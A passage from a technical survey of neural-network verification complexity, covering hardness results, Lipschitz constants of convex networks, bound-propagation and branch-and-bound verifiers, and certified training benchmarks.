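which grows like $n^d$ when $d$ is fixed. For $n = 100$ and $d = 3$ this is 166,751, and a computer that solves a thousand linear programmes a second would finish in under three minutes. For $d = 784$, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, $n^d$ is $10^{1568}$. That overstates the work, because 100 units have only $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. But all of them can occur, and at a billion linear programmes a second they would take 40 trillion years.

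Extra hidden layers can multiply the number of regions. A second hidden layer of 100 units can split each of the 166,751 regions into up to 166,751 pieces, for a total of up to 28 billion. With $h$ hidden layers, the method takes about $n^{hd}$ steps.

An algorithm that confined the explosive growth in running time to $d$, taking $2^d n^2$ steps for example, would be much faster. Froese and colleagues show that none exists unless FPT = W[1]. They start from a version of Clique in which every node has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour, and translate it into a network with one input for each colour. Searching for a ten-node clique in a graph of a million nodes therefore needs only ten inputs. The size of the graph affects only the number of units and their weights.

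The translation gives every node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 have this property. Suppose the red nodes are 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. An input of 8 for green then selects node 8. To reward inputs that select a node, the network has a narrow spike around each node's number $w$:

$$8\,\text{ReLU}(x - w + \tfrac18) - 16\,\text{ReLU}(x - w) + 8\,\text{ReLU}(x - w - \tfrac18).$$

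This function is 1 at $x = w$ and falls to 0 once $x$ is 1/8 away. Similar spikes reward linked pairs. For each link, the network adds the two inputs for its colours and applies a spike that is 1 at the sum of the two nodes' numbers and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4. A hidden unit receives only a weighted sum of the inputs, so this sum has to identify the pair.

If the graph links 2 to 8, 2 to 13, and 8 to 13, the inputs (2, 8, 13) reach the tops of three node spikes. Their pairwise sums, 10, 15, and 21, reach the tops of three link spikes, so the output is 6. Without the link between 8 and 13, the output for the same inputs is 5.

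This also holds for inputs between the whole numbers. The output has six terms, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. No term exceeds 1, so all six must be positive for the output to be above 5. Each input then lies within 1/8 of some node's number, and the sum of any two inputs lies within 1/4 of the sum for the two selected nodes. No other pair's spike reaches that far, because different sums are at least 1 apart, so every selected pair must be linked. For ten colours, the same argument gives the values 55 and 54 used in the result that no approximation factor is achievable.

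Froese and colleagues also concluded, assuming ETH, that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to $d$, which would make going through all the regions essentially optimal. ETH has since been refuted, but the same conclusion follows from Szeider's assumption about the grid version of Clique, because the translation does not use ETH.

The search is NP-hard even for a deep network that takes a single number as input. To show this, Froese and colleagues start from the problem of satisfying a formula with exactly $k$ true variables, and encode the choice of variables as one number. With 1,000 variables and $k = 3$, the input 137,042,860 means that variables 137, 42 and 860 are true. The first layers extract these three indices one at a time, and the remaining layers evaluate the formula.

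### Narrow layers

Verification is easy for networks with one unit per layer. Its complexity is unknown for two units per layer, and it is NP-complete for three if the network may be deep. *Iterated Narrow Networks* examines networks with four units per layer, run either once or repeatedly. When run repeatedly, the network turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become its next input. A tester could use such a network to model a controller together with the machine it controls, with each run advancing the state by one control step. The task is to decide whether any starting point in a given box reaches a bad region within $T$ runs.

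The difficulty depends on how the tester specifies $T$:

- If the tester writes $T$ in unary, as a row of $T$ marks, the problem is NP-complete. The description is then at least as long as the run, so a checker can simulate the whole run in polynomial time.
- If the tester writes $T$ in binary, 30 digits are enough for a limit of a billion runs, and the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. It is provably larger than NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists here, whether or not P equals NP.
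- If there is no limit on the number of runs, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always gives the right answer.

Approximating the worst output to within an additive error below 1/4 is still NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable in the same three cases. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function does not help much either. With six units per layer, a version of the single-run problem that allows a small tolerance is NP-complete for most common smooth activation functions.

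The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and a third holds intermediate results. Because a ReLU network's output is continuous, the proof can't use the simplest encoding, which treats the symbols 0 and 1 as the digits of a binary fraction. Reading the first digit would require the output to jump at 1/2.

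The paper instead uses base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Codes that begin with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and codes that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The gap leaves room for a gradual rise:

$$\text{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - 8\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34).$$

The tape 0, 1, 1 has the code 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64, and lead gives 1 for this code. The network moves one place along the tape by multiplying the code by 4 and subtracting 1, which leaves 15/16, the code for the remaining symbols 1, 1.

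This works only for valid codes, and most points in a box are not valid codes. At $x = 0.6$, for example, lead gives 1.8, which matches neither symbol. From such a point the network might reach the bad region even though no run of the machine does, and the proof would fail. An extra layer at the start could not repair the inputs. Gaps separate the valid codes from one another, and a continuous function cannot cross a gap, so the layer would have to turn every point in the box into the same code.

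The fourth number, which the paper calls a certificate, solves this problem by acting as a warning flag. It does not bound the network's behaviour. Before each step, the network computes an error that is 0 if the next digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise. For $x = 0.6$ the error is 0.4. The fourth number records the largest error so far, so once it rises above 0 it never returns to 0. The bad region contains only points whose fourth number is 0, so a starting point can reach it only if the machine has read only valid digits, in which case the network has simulated a genuine run.

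The undecidability result also requires exact arithmetic. Each step along the tape multiplies a number by 4, so a rounding error grows by a factor of $4^k$ over $k$ steps, and a standard 64-bit number holds only about 26 base-4 digits. Four such numbers have at most $2^{256}$ possible combinations, so on an actual computer the problem is decidable in principle, although that is too many to search. *Iterated Narrow Networks* conjectures that the problem also becomes easier for networks that never magnify the difference between two inputs.

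### Convex networks and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant measures how much a network can magnify a change. For a network with one output, it is the greatest value of

$$\frac{|f(x) - f(y)|}{\|x - y\|}$$

over all pairs of different inputs. If the output is 3 above a decision threshold and the Lipschitz constant is 10, no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse the decision. The constant depends on how the tester measures the size of a change: by the sum of the changes to each input (ℓ1), by Euclidean distance (ℓ2), or by the largest single change (ℓ∞).

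A ReLU network has a constant slope within each region, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope in any region. Checking every region finds this constant, but computing it exactly for general networks is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and also W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues prove both results for all three ways of measuring a change.

One natural restriction is to allow no negative weights after the first layer of a ReLU network, which makes the network convex. Its output halfway between two inputs then never exceeds the average of its outputs at those inputs. Linear programming finds the smallest output of such a network in polynomial time. This solves the search for the worst input when low outputs are dangerous, as with a safety margin. If high outputs are dangerous, the search remains NP-hard, because the network that encodes Max-Cut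 with positive weights is convex.

The simplest convex networks add up $n$ units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^n \text{ReLU}(a_r \cdot x).$$

In each region, the slope is the sum of the vectors $a_r$ for the active units. The slopes that occur in the network's regions are exactly the corners of a zonotope, the set of all vectors $\lambda_1 a_1 + \dots + \lambda_n a_n$ with each $\lambda_r$ between 0 and 1. The longest vector in this zonotope ends at a corner, so its length is the network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

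Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the vectors (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their zonotope is a hexagon whose farthest corner, (2, 2), is the sum of all three vectors, so the Lipschitz constant is about 2.83. If the third vector were (−1, −1) instead, all three would cancel, and the greatest possible length would be 1.41, reached for example by adding only the first two. With $n$ vectors, there are $2^n$ ways to choose which ones to add.

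For two of the three measures of change, the tester can avoid most of these choices. Under ℓ1, the most effective attack puts the whole change into one input, so only the largest coordinate of the slope matters. The tester can find the highest and lowest value of each coordinate separately, which takes $2d$ linear programmes. Under ℓ∞, an attacker can change every input by the full amount, so the sum of the coordinates' absolute values matters. This sum is linear once the sign of each coordinate is fixed, so the tester solves one linear programme for each of the $2^d$ combinations of signs. Ten inputs need 1,024 linear programmes, but 784 inputs would need about $10^{236}$. The ℓ∞ problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in $d$, although it is NP-hard when $d$ is unlimited. Froese and colleagues prove that both methods work for convex networks of any depth.

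The Euclidean length of a vector does not reduce to a finite list of linear functions, and for several years nobody knew whether a similar method existed. Two papers from August 2026, one by Das and colleagues and the other *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* by Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, prove that no such method exists unless FPT = W[1]. Das and colleagues also mention two other independent proofs, one from an AI pipeline in July, and describe how language models found the first versions of their own proofs.

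The earlier translation from coloured Clique uses subtraction to make its spikes. A convex network cannot subtract one unit from another, so Das and colleagues use the geometry of a circle instead. Their proof relies on the Lipschitz constant of these simple convex networks being equal to the greatest output on any input of length 1. Their network has two inputs for each colour, which form a plane. Each node of that colour corresponds to a pair of opposite points on a circle in that plane.

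One part of the network uses the edges of the polygon that joins these points. For an input of length 1, its output is $1 - D^2/2$, where $D$ is the distance to the nearest input that encodes exactly one node of each colour. The other part gives a higher output for linked pairs. A sum of positive units cannot form isolated spikes, but Das and colleagues prove that it can give $1 + \delta$ at the points for linked pairs and exactly 1 at those for unlinked pairs, for some small $\delta > 0$. They multiply this second part by a factor small enough that moving away from a valid choice cannot gain more in the second part than it loses in the first. The greatest output then shows whether some choice of nodes is fully linked. Searching for a clique of ten nodes requires a network with 20 inputs.

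Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's proof needs more inputs but uses simpler networks, in which all weights are whole numbers, every hidden unit uses at most nine inputs, and every output weight is 1. Das and colleagues extend the hardness result to every measure $\ell_p$ with $p$ rational and strictly between 1 and infinity. Within this family, only the two extremes, $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, have the shortcuts described above.

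### Fixed and high accuracy

A tester who needs only an approximate Euclidean Lipschitz constant has a much easier search when there are few inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana describe a simple method for the convex networks above. The tester chooses a set of directions so that every possible direction is close to at least one of them. For each chosen direction $u$, the tester adds up every $a_r$ for which $a_r \cdot u$ is positive. No vector in the zonotope reaches further in direction $u$ than this sum. The tester then keeps the longest sum.

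If the longest vector in the zonotope has length $R$ and makes an angle $\theta$ with the nearest chosen direction, the method finds a vector of length at least $R\cos\theta$. With two inputs and eight evenly spaced directions, every vector is within 22.5° of one of them, which guarantees 92% of $R$. Eighty directions guarantee 99.92%, so using ten times as many directions reduces the error by a factor of about 100. With $d$ inputs, the same improvement requires about $10^{d-1}$ times as many directions. That factor is 100 for three inputs and a billion for ten.

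The number of directions does not depend on the number of units, so for a fixed error the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. High accuracy is different. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic algorithm can achieve every relative error ε in time

$$g(d) \cdot \text{poly}(\text{input size},\ 1/\varepsilon).$$

The reduction produces networks whose Lipschitz constant is slightly larger if the original problem has a solution. The relative difference shrinks only like a fixed power of the problem's size, so an ε small enough to detect it still keeps $1/\varepsilon$ polynomial. An algorithm with the running time above would therefore solve a W[1]-hard problem too quickly, so the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ has to grow with the number of inputs.

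Vladimir Shenmaier's randomised method runs in time $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^d$ times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the fraction by which the method's answer may fall short of the exact one. With ten inputs, the first factor is about 10 million for an error of 50%, 17 trillion for 10%, and $10^{23}$ for 1%. If the network has 1,000 units, its zonotope has at most $5 \times 10^{21}$ corners, so at 1% this method could take longer than finding the exact answer by checking every corner.

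Constant accuracy is computationally feasible here because the units cannot cancel one another. Without convexity, even a very rough estimate can be hard to guarantee. According to Froese and colleagues, Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that for networks with two hidden layers it is NP-hard to approximate the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant within a factor of order $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed ε > 0, where $N$ is the length of the network's description. For a description of a million bits and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 250,000, ignoring a constant.

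Later work rules out approximation within any finite factor. The proof takes a network with one hidden layer for which it is hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and passes the output through one more ReLU unit. If the original output is never positive, the new output is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the constant is positive. An approximation within any finite factor would distinguish these two cases and so solve the hard problem. Froese and colleagues show that this problem is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so a tester cannot avoid the difficulty by accepting low accuracy on networks with few inputs.

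In the table, $n$ is the number of units in each hidden layer and $d$ is the number of inputs. Running times omit polynomial factors.

| Restriction | Target | Best known algorithm | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer | Greatest output, exactly or within any factor | $n^d$ regions | NP-hard; W[1]-hard in $d$ |
| One input, $h$ hidden layers | Greatest output, exactly or within any factor | $n^h$ intervals | NP-hard if $h$ is unlimited |
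| Four units per layer, one run | Whether a bad output is possible | Exponential time | NP-complete |
| Four units per layer, at most $T$ runs, $T$ in binary | Whether a bad output is possible | Doubly exponential time | NEXP-complete |
| Four units per layer, unlimited runs | Whether a bad output is possible | None can exist | Undecidable |
| Convex | Smallest output | Linear programming | Solvable in polynomial time |
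| Convex | ℓ1 Lipschitz constant | $2d$ linear programmes | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Convex | ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant | $2^d$ linear programmes | NP-hard if $d$ is unlimited |
| Convex, one hidden layer | Euclidean Lipschitz constant, exactly | $n^{d-1}$ corners | NP-hard; W[1]-hard in $d$ |
| Convex, one hidden layer | Euclidean Lipschitz constant, within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ directions | No $g(d)\cdot\text{poly}(\text{size}, 1/\varepsilon)$ algorithm unless FPT = W[1] |
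| Two hidden layers, not convex | Lipschitz constant within any factor | $n^{2d}$ regions | NP-hard; W[1]-hard in $d$ |

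## Certified bounds for a particular network

A tester who has to approve one network can use a method that gives useless bounds for other networks. For example, if a controller's output must stay below 0.6, a proof that it never exceeds 0.55 is enough, even if the true maximum is 0.5.

The network used as an example below is

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

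The network's output is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 0.5 at $x = 1/2$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. We can plot this because there is only one input. A verifier needs a method that also works with thousands of inputs, so it starts from the values each unit can take.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every value the network computes, one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. Applying ReLU to the sum's lower and upper limits then gives the limits for the unit's output.

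In the example, the first unit receives a number between −1 and 1 and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The second receives a number between −3/2 and 1/2 and outputs a number between 0 and 1/2. The network's output is therefore at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the limit of 0.6, because the calculation bounds each unit separately even though both depend on the same $x$.

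### Two lines for each unit

Linear relaxation keeps $x$ in the calculation until the end. Suppose a unit's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the unit outputs $z$ itself, and if $u \le 0$ it outputs 0. Otherwise the unit is called unstable, and its output lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

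(Here α is a slope, not an approximation ratio.) The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line passes through the origin and is a valid bound for any slope from 0 to 1.

In 2018 Weng and colleagues gave both lines the slope $u/(u-l)$. The first unit in the example has $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so its slope is 1/2. The second has $l = -3/2$ and $u = 1/2$, so its slope is 1/4. An upper bound on $f$ needs the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, which $f$ subtracts:

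$$f(x) \;\le\; \tfrac12(x+1) - 2\cdot\tfrac14\big(x - \tfrac12\big) \;=\; \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 \;=\; 0.75.$$

The $x$ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 1 to 0.75.

For a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative, then does the same for the layer before. It ends with a linear function $a \cdot x + c$ of the inputs. If each input may move by at most ε from $x_0$, the greatest value of this function is

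$$a\cdot x_0 + c + \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

The limits $l$ and $u$ for a hidden unit come from treating that unit as the output of a smaller network, or from intervals.

Weng and colleagues turned such bounds into certified radii by trying different values of ε. On small networks, where Reluplex could find the exact minimum adversarial distortion, that minimum was two to three times the certified radius. Their method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, and it handled networks with over 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core. The factor of two to three was measured only on those small networks, so it does not contradict the ln n barrier.

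### Optimised slopes

Since every lower slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, the verifier can look for the best one. With slope α for the second unit, the bound in the example is

$$\max_{-1\le x\le 1}\Big[\tfrac12(x+1) - 2\alpha\big(x-\tfrac12\big)\Big] \;=\; \tfrac12 + \alpha + \big|\tfrac12 - 2\alpha\big|.$$

The bound is 1 for α = 0, 0.75 for α = 1/4 and 3 for α = 1. An older rule of thumb sets α to either 0 or 1, whichever makes the area between the two lines smaller, which here is 0. Five gradient steps of 0.05 from α = 0 lower the bound to 0.75.

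In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used gradients in this way to tune the slopes of all unstable units together, a method now called α-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the loop. The verifier first computes intervals for every layer. It then builds the two lines for each unit, combines them into a bound on the output, moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any slope outside the range from 0 to 1. The user can stop at any time because every setting of the slopes gives a valid bound.

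No slope gives a better bound than 0.75 in the example, because at $x = 1/2$ the two lines allow the first unit to output 0.75 while the second outputs 0. More generally, if the limits $l$ and $u$ stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear programme that requires each unstable unit's output to lie in the triangle formed by 0, $z$ and the upper line. Xu and colleagues point out that gradient methods can give better bounds than that programme on deeper networks, because they can also tighten the limits of the hidden units.

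These bounds can be arbitrarily loose. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on the same interval, using two separate units. The output is always 0, but the relaxation allows the first unit to output 1/2 at $x = 0$ while the second outputs 0, so no choice of slopes gives an upper bound below 1/2. Multiplying both output weights by a million raises the bound to 500,000, although the true maximum is still 0.

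### Branch and bound

When the bound is too weak, the verifier can split the problem. In the example, it might treat the first unit's inactive and active cases separately.

- **For $x$ below 0**, both units are inactive, so $f(x) = 0$.
- **For $x$ from 0 to 1**, the first unit outputs $x$. The second receives a number between −1/2 and 1/2, so its slope $u/(u-l)$ is now 1/2, and

$$f(x) \;\le\; x - 2\cdot\tfrac12\big(x - \tfrac12\big) \;=\; 0.5.$$

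The larger of the two bounds is 0.5, which is the exact maximum, so the limit of 0.6 holds. The second unit is still unstable in the right half, but splitting the first unit was enough because it also narrowed the second unit's range.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier discards every part whose bound meets the requirement and splits the others, usually at the unit where a split is expected to improve the bound most. It stops when no parts are left, which proves that the network meets the requirement, or when it finds an input that violates it. With a limit of 0.4, for example, it would find $x = 1/2$. If time runs out first, the largest bound among all the parts is still valid for the whole network.

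A split on a hidden unit is harder to use when there are many inputs. Each input's limits define a box, but a condition such as "unit 37 is inactive" may cut that box at an angle, and the simple formula for the maximum over a box no longer applies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem by adding a multiple β ≥ 0 of the condition to the bound. Suppose the verifier in the example had split the second unit, at $x = 1/2$. In the left part that unit is inactive, and

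$$f(x) \;\le\; \tfrac12(x+1) + \beta\big(\tfrac12 - x\big).$$

The added term is never negative where $x$ is below 1/2, so the bound holds there for every β. With β = 0, the maximum over the original interval is 1, which is worse than before the split. With β = 1/2, the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is 0.75. If the verifier also uses the condition to lower the first unit's upper limit from 1 to 1/2, the upper line becomes $(x+1)/3$, and β = 1/3 gives exactly 0.5.

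The verifier can use the same multipliers to detect impossible cases. After splitting both units, it must consider the case where the first is inactive and the second active, which would require $x$ to be both below 0 and at least 1/2. A method that ignored these conditions would use $f(x) = 1 - 2x$, get a bound of 3 at $x = -1$, and have no units left to split. Xu and colleagues found that this makes branch and bound incomplete, so they call a linear programming solver when needed to check whether a case is possible. With two multipliers for the two conditions, the verifier can push the bound on the impossible case below any number and discard the case.

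Unlike linear programming solvers, gradient steps and matrix multiplications run well on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a thousand times over branch and bound that uses linear programming. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the current tool can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

That tool, α,β-CROWN, combines all these methods. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), it first tries optimised slopes and begins splitting only if they do not settle the question. Its developers say in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that it also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of unit states,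 and an exact integer programming solver for smaller networks. α,β-CROWN took first place in that competition.

### Why the number of splits can explode

Branch and bound always finishes once it has split every unstable unit, but with $N$ of them that can mean up to $2^N$ parts.

To see how quickly the work can grow, consider a network that combines $n$ copies of the example, with $n$ inputs and output $f(x_1) + \dots + f(x_n)$. Its true maximum is $n/2$, and the tester wants to prove a limit of $n/2 + 0.2$. An unsplit copy contributes 0.75 to the bound. After a split at zero, it contributes 0.5 in the right half and 0 in the left half. Where all the inputs are positive, one unsplit copy would put the bound 0.25 above the true maximum, so the verifier has to split every copy. Elsewhere, each copy in its left half lowers the bound by 0.5, which offsets the excess from two unsplit copies.

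If $P(n)$ is the number of parts needed for the proof, then

$$P(n) = P(n-1) + P(n-3), \qquad P(n) = 1 \text{ for } n \le 0,$$

because a right half deals with one copy and a left half with three. The proof takes 60 parts for ten copies, 2,745 for twenty and about $5 \times 10^{16}$ for a hundred. Processing 10,000 parts at once would still leave five trillion rounds. Anyone who noticed that the copies are independent could bound each one separately, with only 200 parts in total, but most networks do not come apart like this.

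In practice the number of splits depends heavily on the network and the size of the region. In a small region around one image, many units never change state, and the verifier can discard many parts early.

### Relaxations with a factor known in advance

For a few kinds of classifier, a relaxation comes with a guarantee that we can prove before running it. The simplest is a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of $b \cdot x + c$. If each input may change by at most δ, the exact worst case is to move every input by δ in the direction given by the sign of its weight.

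*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) extended this to classifiers that decide by the sign of a quadratic polynomial, which may contain products of two inputs. For $n$ inputs and a radius δ, its algorithm either proves that no change of at most δ per input reverses the decision, or finds a change of at most $C\delta\sqrt{\log n}$ per input that does, for some constant $C$. The algorithm is randomised, and the user can make its probability of failure as small as desired.

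Like the 1.14-ratio algorithm for Max-Cut, this one uses semidefinite programming. It replaces each number $z_i$ with a vector and each product $z_i z_j$ with the dot product of two vectors. A computer can solve this relaxed problem in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. For example, consider the polynomial $-(z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3)$ with each $z_i$ between −1 and 1. Three numbers cannot all have opposite signs, so the true maximum is 1, reached for example at (1, 1, −1). But three vectors of length 1 can point 120° apart, which makes every dot product −1/2 and gives a value of 1.5. The relaxed maximum is never below the true one, so if it is too small to reverse the network's decision, this certifies that no allowed input can reverse it.

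Otherwise the algorithm turns the vectors back into numbers by projecting them on a random direction. (If the polynomial also has linear terms, one extra vector stands for the constant 1, and the algorithm treats the components along it separately.) The expected product of two projections equals the dot product of their vectors, so on average the polynomial reaches the relaxed value. But a projection can be longer than the original vector. Each random part has a standard deviation of at most δ. The factor in the radius comes from the largest of the $n$ random parts, which is typically around $\delta\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or 3.7δ for 784 inputs.

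A much better factor is unlikely. Awasthi and colleagues note that improving it would improve the best known approximation ratio, of order log n, for a well-studied problem, Quadratic Programming. Approximating that problem within $(\log n)^c$ is hard for some constant $c > 0$, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

They also use the algorithm to train classifiers. The learner proposes a quadratic classifier and runs the algorithm around each training example. Every successful attack becomes a new constraint that the next proposal has to meet. If some quadratic classifier makes no errors under changes of size δ, the learner can find, in polynomial time, a quadratic classifier with a small error rate under changes smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. For linear classifiers, the guarantee holds for changes of the full size δ.

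For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the same approach gives certificates and attacks but no approximation factor known in advance. It rewrites ReLU(z) as $(z + |z|)/2$ and each absolute value that raises the objective as the maximum of $yz$ for $y$ between −1 and 1, which introduces products. On the running example it again proves only 0.75. Awasthi and colleagues could guarantee a factor only under conditions on the solution of the relaxed problem, which nobody can check before solving that problem. They needed such conditions because the hardness results rule out even a polynomial factor for these networks in general, unless P = NP.

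Awasthi and colleagues used the method to attack a network with 1,024 hidden units, testing it on handwritten digits with brightness changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 244 of 800 images where projected gradient descent had failed. Projected gradient descent is a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss. Each relaxed problem took about 200 seconds to solve on a desktop computer.

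*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) proves two guarantees for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as tanh or sigmoid. ReLU does not qualify because its slope jumps at zero. Both guarantees use Euclidean distance to measure changes.

The first applies when the radius ε is small enough. Let ν be the steepness of the output at the original input, and let $L$ be a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the input moves. If ε is below $\nu/(2L)$, the gradient cannot turn far within the permitted region. The following iteration then converges to the exact worst input: compute the gradient at the current point, then move a distance ε from the original input in that direction. If ε is $\nu/(3L)$, the error bound halves with every step.

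The second method works for any radius ε. It replaces the output with its quadratic approximation around the original input, which semidefinite programming can maximise exactly over a Euclidean ball. The result is within $\kappa\varepsilon^3$ of the true maximum, where κ depends on the weights and on the third derivative of the activation function. For 100 tanh units with output weights of 0.1 and input weight vectors of length 1, κ is about 3.3, so the error is at most 0.0033 for a radius of 0.1 but could be as large as 3.3 for a radius of 1. Dvijotham and colleagues say that these assumptions are strong and that most practical networks do not meet them.

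| Classifier or network | Permitted change | Guarantee known in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | At most δ per input | Exact |
| Quadratic polynomial | At most δ per input | Radius within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ |
| One hidden layer, smooth activation | Euclidean distance below $\nu/(2L)$ | Converges to the exact worst input |
| One hidden layer, smooth activation | Any Euclidean distance ε | Additive error at most $\kappa\varepsilon^3$ |
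| One hidden layer, ReLU | At most δ per input | A valid certificate or attack, with no general factor |

### Training a network to have tight bounds

How tight a bound is depends on the weights, even for networks that compute the same function. On the interval from −1 to 1, the running example equals

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12 - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x)\big).$$

Intervals are now enough to prove that the output is at most 0.5. Neither inner unit can output less than 0, so the outer unit receives at most 0.5. For the original network, intervals gave only the weaker upper bound of 1.

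Certified training is a way to find weights with this property. Ideally, training would minimise the greatest loss over all permitted changes to each example, but computing that maximum exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on an attacked input, which is a lower bound on this maximum, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound from a verifier's relaxation and so improves what the verifier can prove.

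*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that plain intervals, the loosest relaxation, work better for training than tighter ones, and attributes this to their smoother and more continuous loss. Training on intervals alone makes networks easy to verify but much less accurate. The best recent methods therefore combine the interval bound with the loss on attacked inputs, and use branch and bound to tighten the bounds that are still loose.

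*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on networks with the same architecture. One network is first trained adversarially. A second network then learns to match the first one's outputs, even on attacked images, while an interval term keeps its bounds tight. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proves that no permitted change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet contain small photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

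| Images and largest change per pixel | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | About 0 |
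| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.4% | 93.8% | About 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |

The last two columns bracket the true share of images on which the network withstands every permitted change. For the certified network in the second row, that share lies between 65.1% and 68.4%. For the adversarially trained network above it, the share could be anywhere from about 0 to 72.4%. That network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it. (The zeros are estimates, since Melis and colleagues tried only ten images per network and the verifier proved none of them within 1,000 seconds each.)

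Ordinary accuracy drops slightly for digits, but for CIFAR-10 it drops by about 9 points with changes of 2/255, or two brightness levels, and 20 points with changes of eight levels.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that a single pair of ordinary and certified accuracies is a poor basis for comparing methods, because each method can trade one for the other. They retuned four existing methods across the whole range of this trade-off. With changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one of them reached 82.0% ordinary and 64.1% certified accuracy, almost three points higher in ordinary accuracy and one point lower in certified accuracy than the network in the table. On TinyImageNet, another reached 39.8% ordinary and 30.7% certified accuracy, compared with the newer method's 28.2% certified accuracy.

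Progress has been slower for larger changes. At 8/255, interval training, the oldest of the four methods, reached 51.0% ordinary accuracy and 35.4% certified accuracy after retuning, while a much newer method reached 54.2% and 35.3%. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that newer methods have a considerably smaller advantage when the older ones are tuned as carefully. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test images, as is common in the field. Results were worse when they used separate images instead, so published figures probably overstate how well these networks do on new images.

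In their data, linear relaxation alone certified 51.4% of the images for one published training method at 2/255, and complete verification by branch and bound raised this to 63.2%. At 8/255, the gain was less than one percentage point. Most of the achievable proofs come quickly. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time for one set of CIFAR-10 networks from 1,311 to 208 hours and left the trade-off between the two accuracies unchanged.

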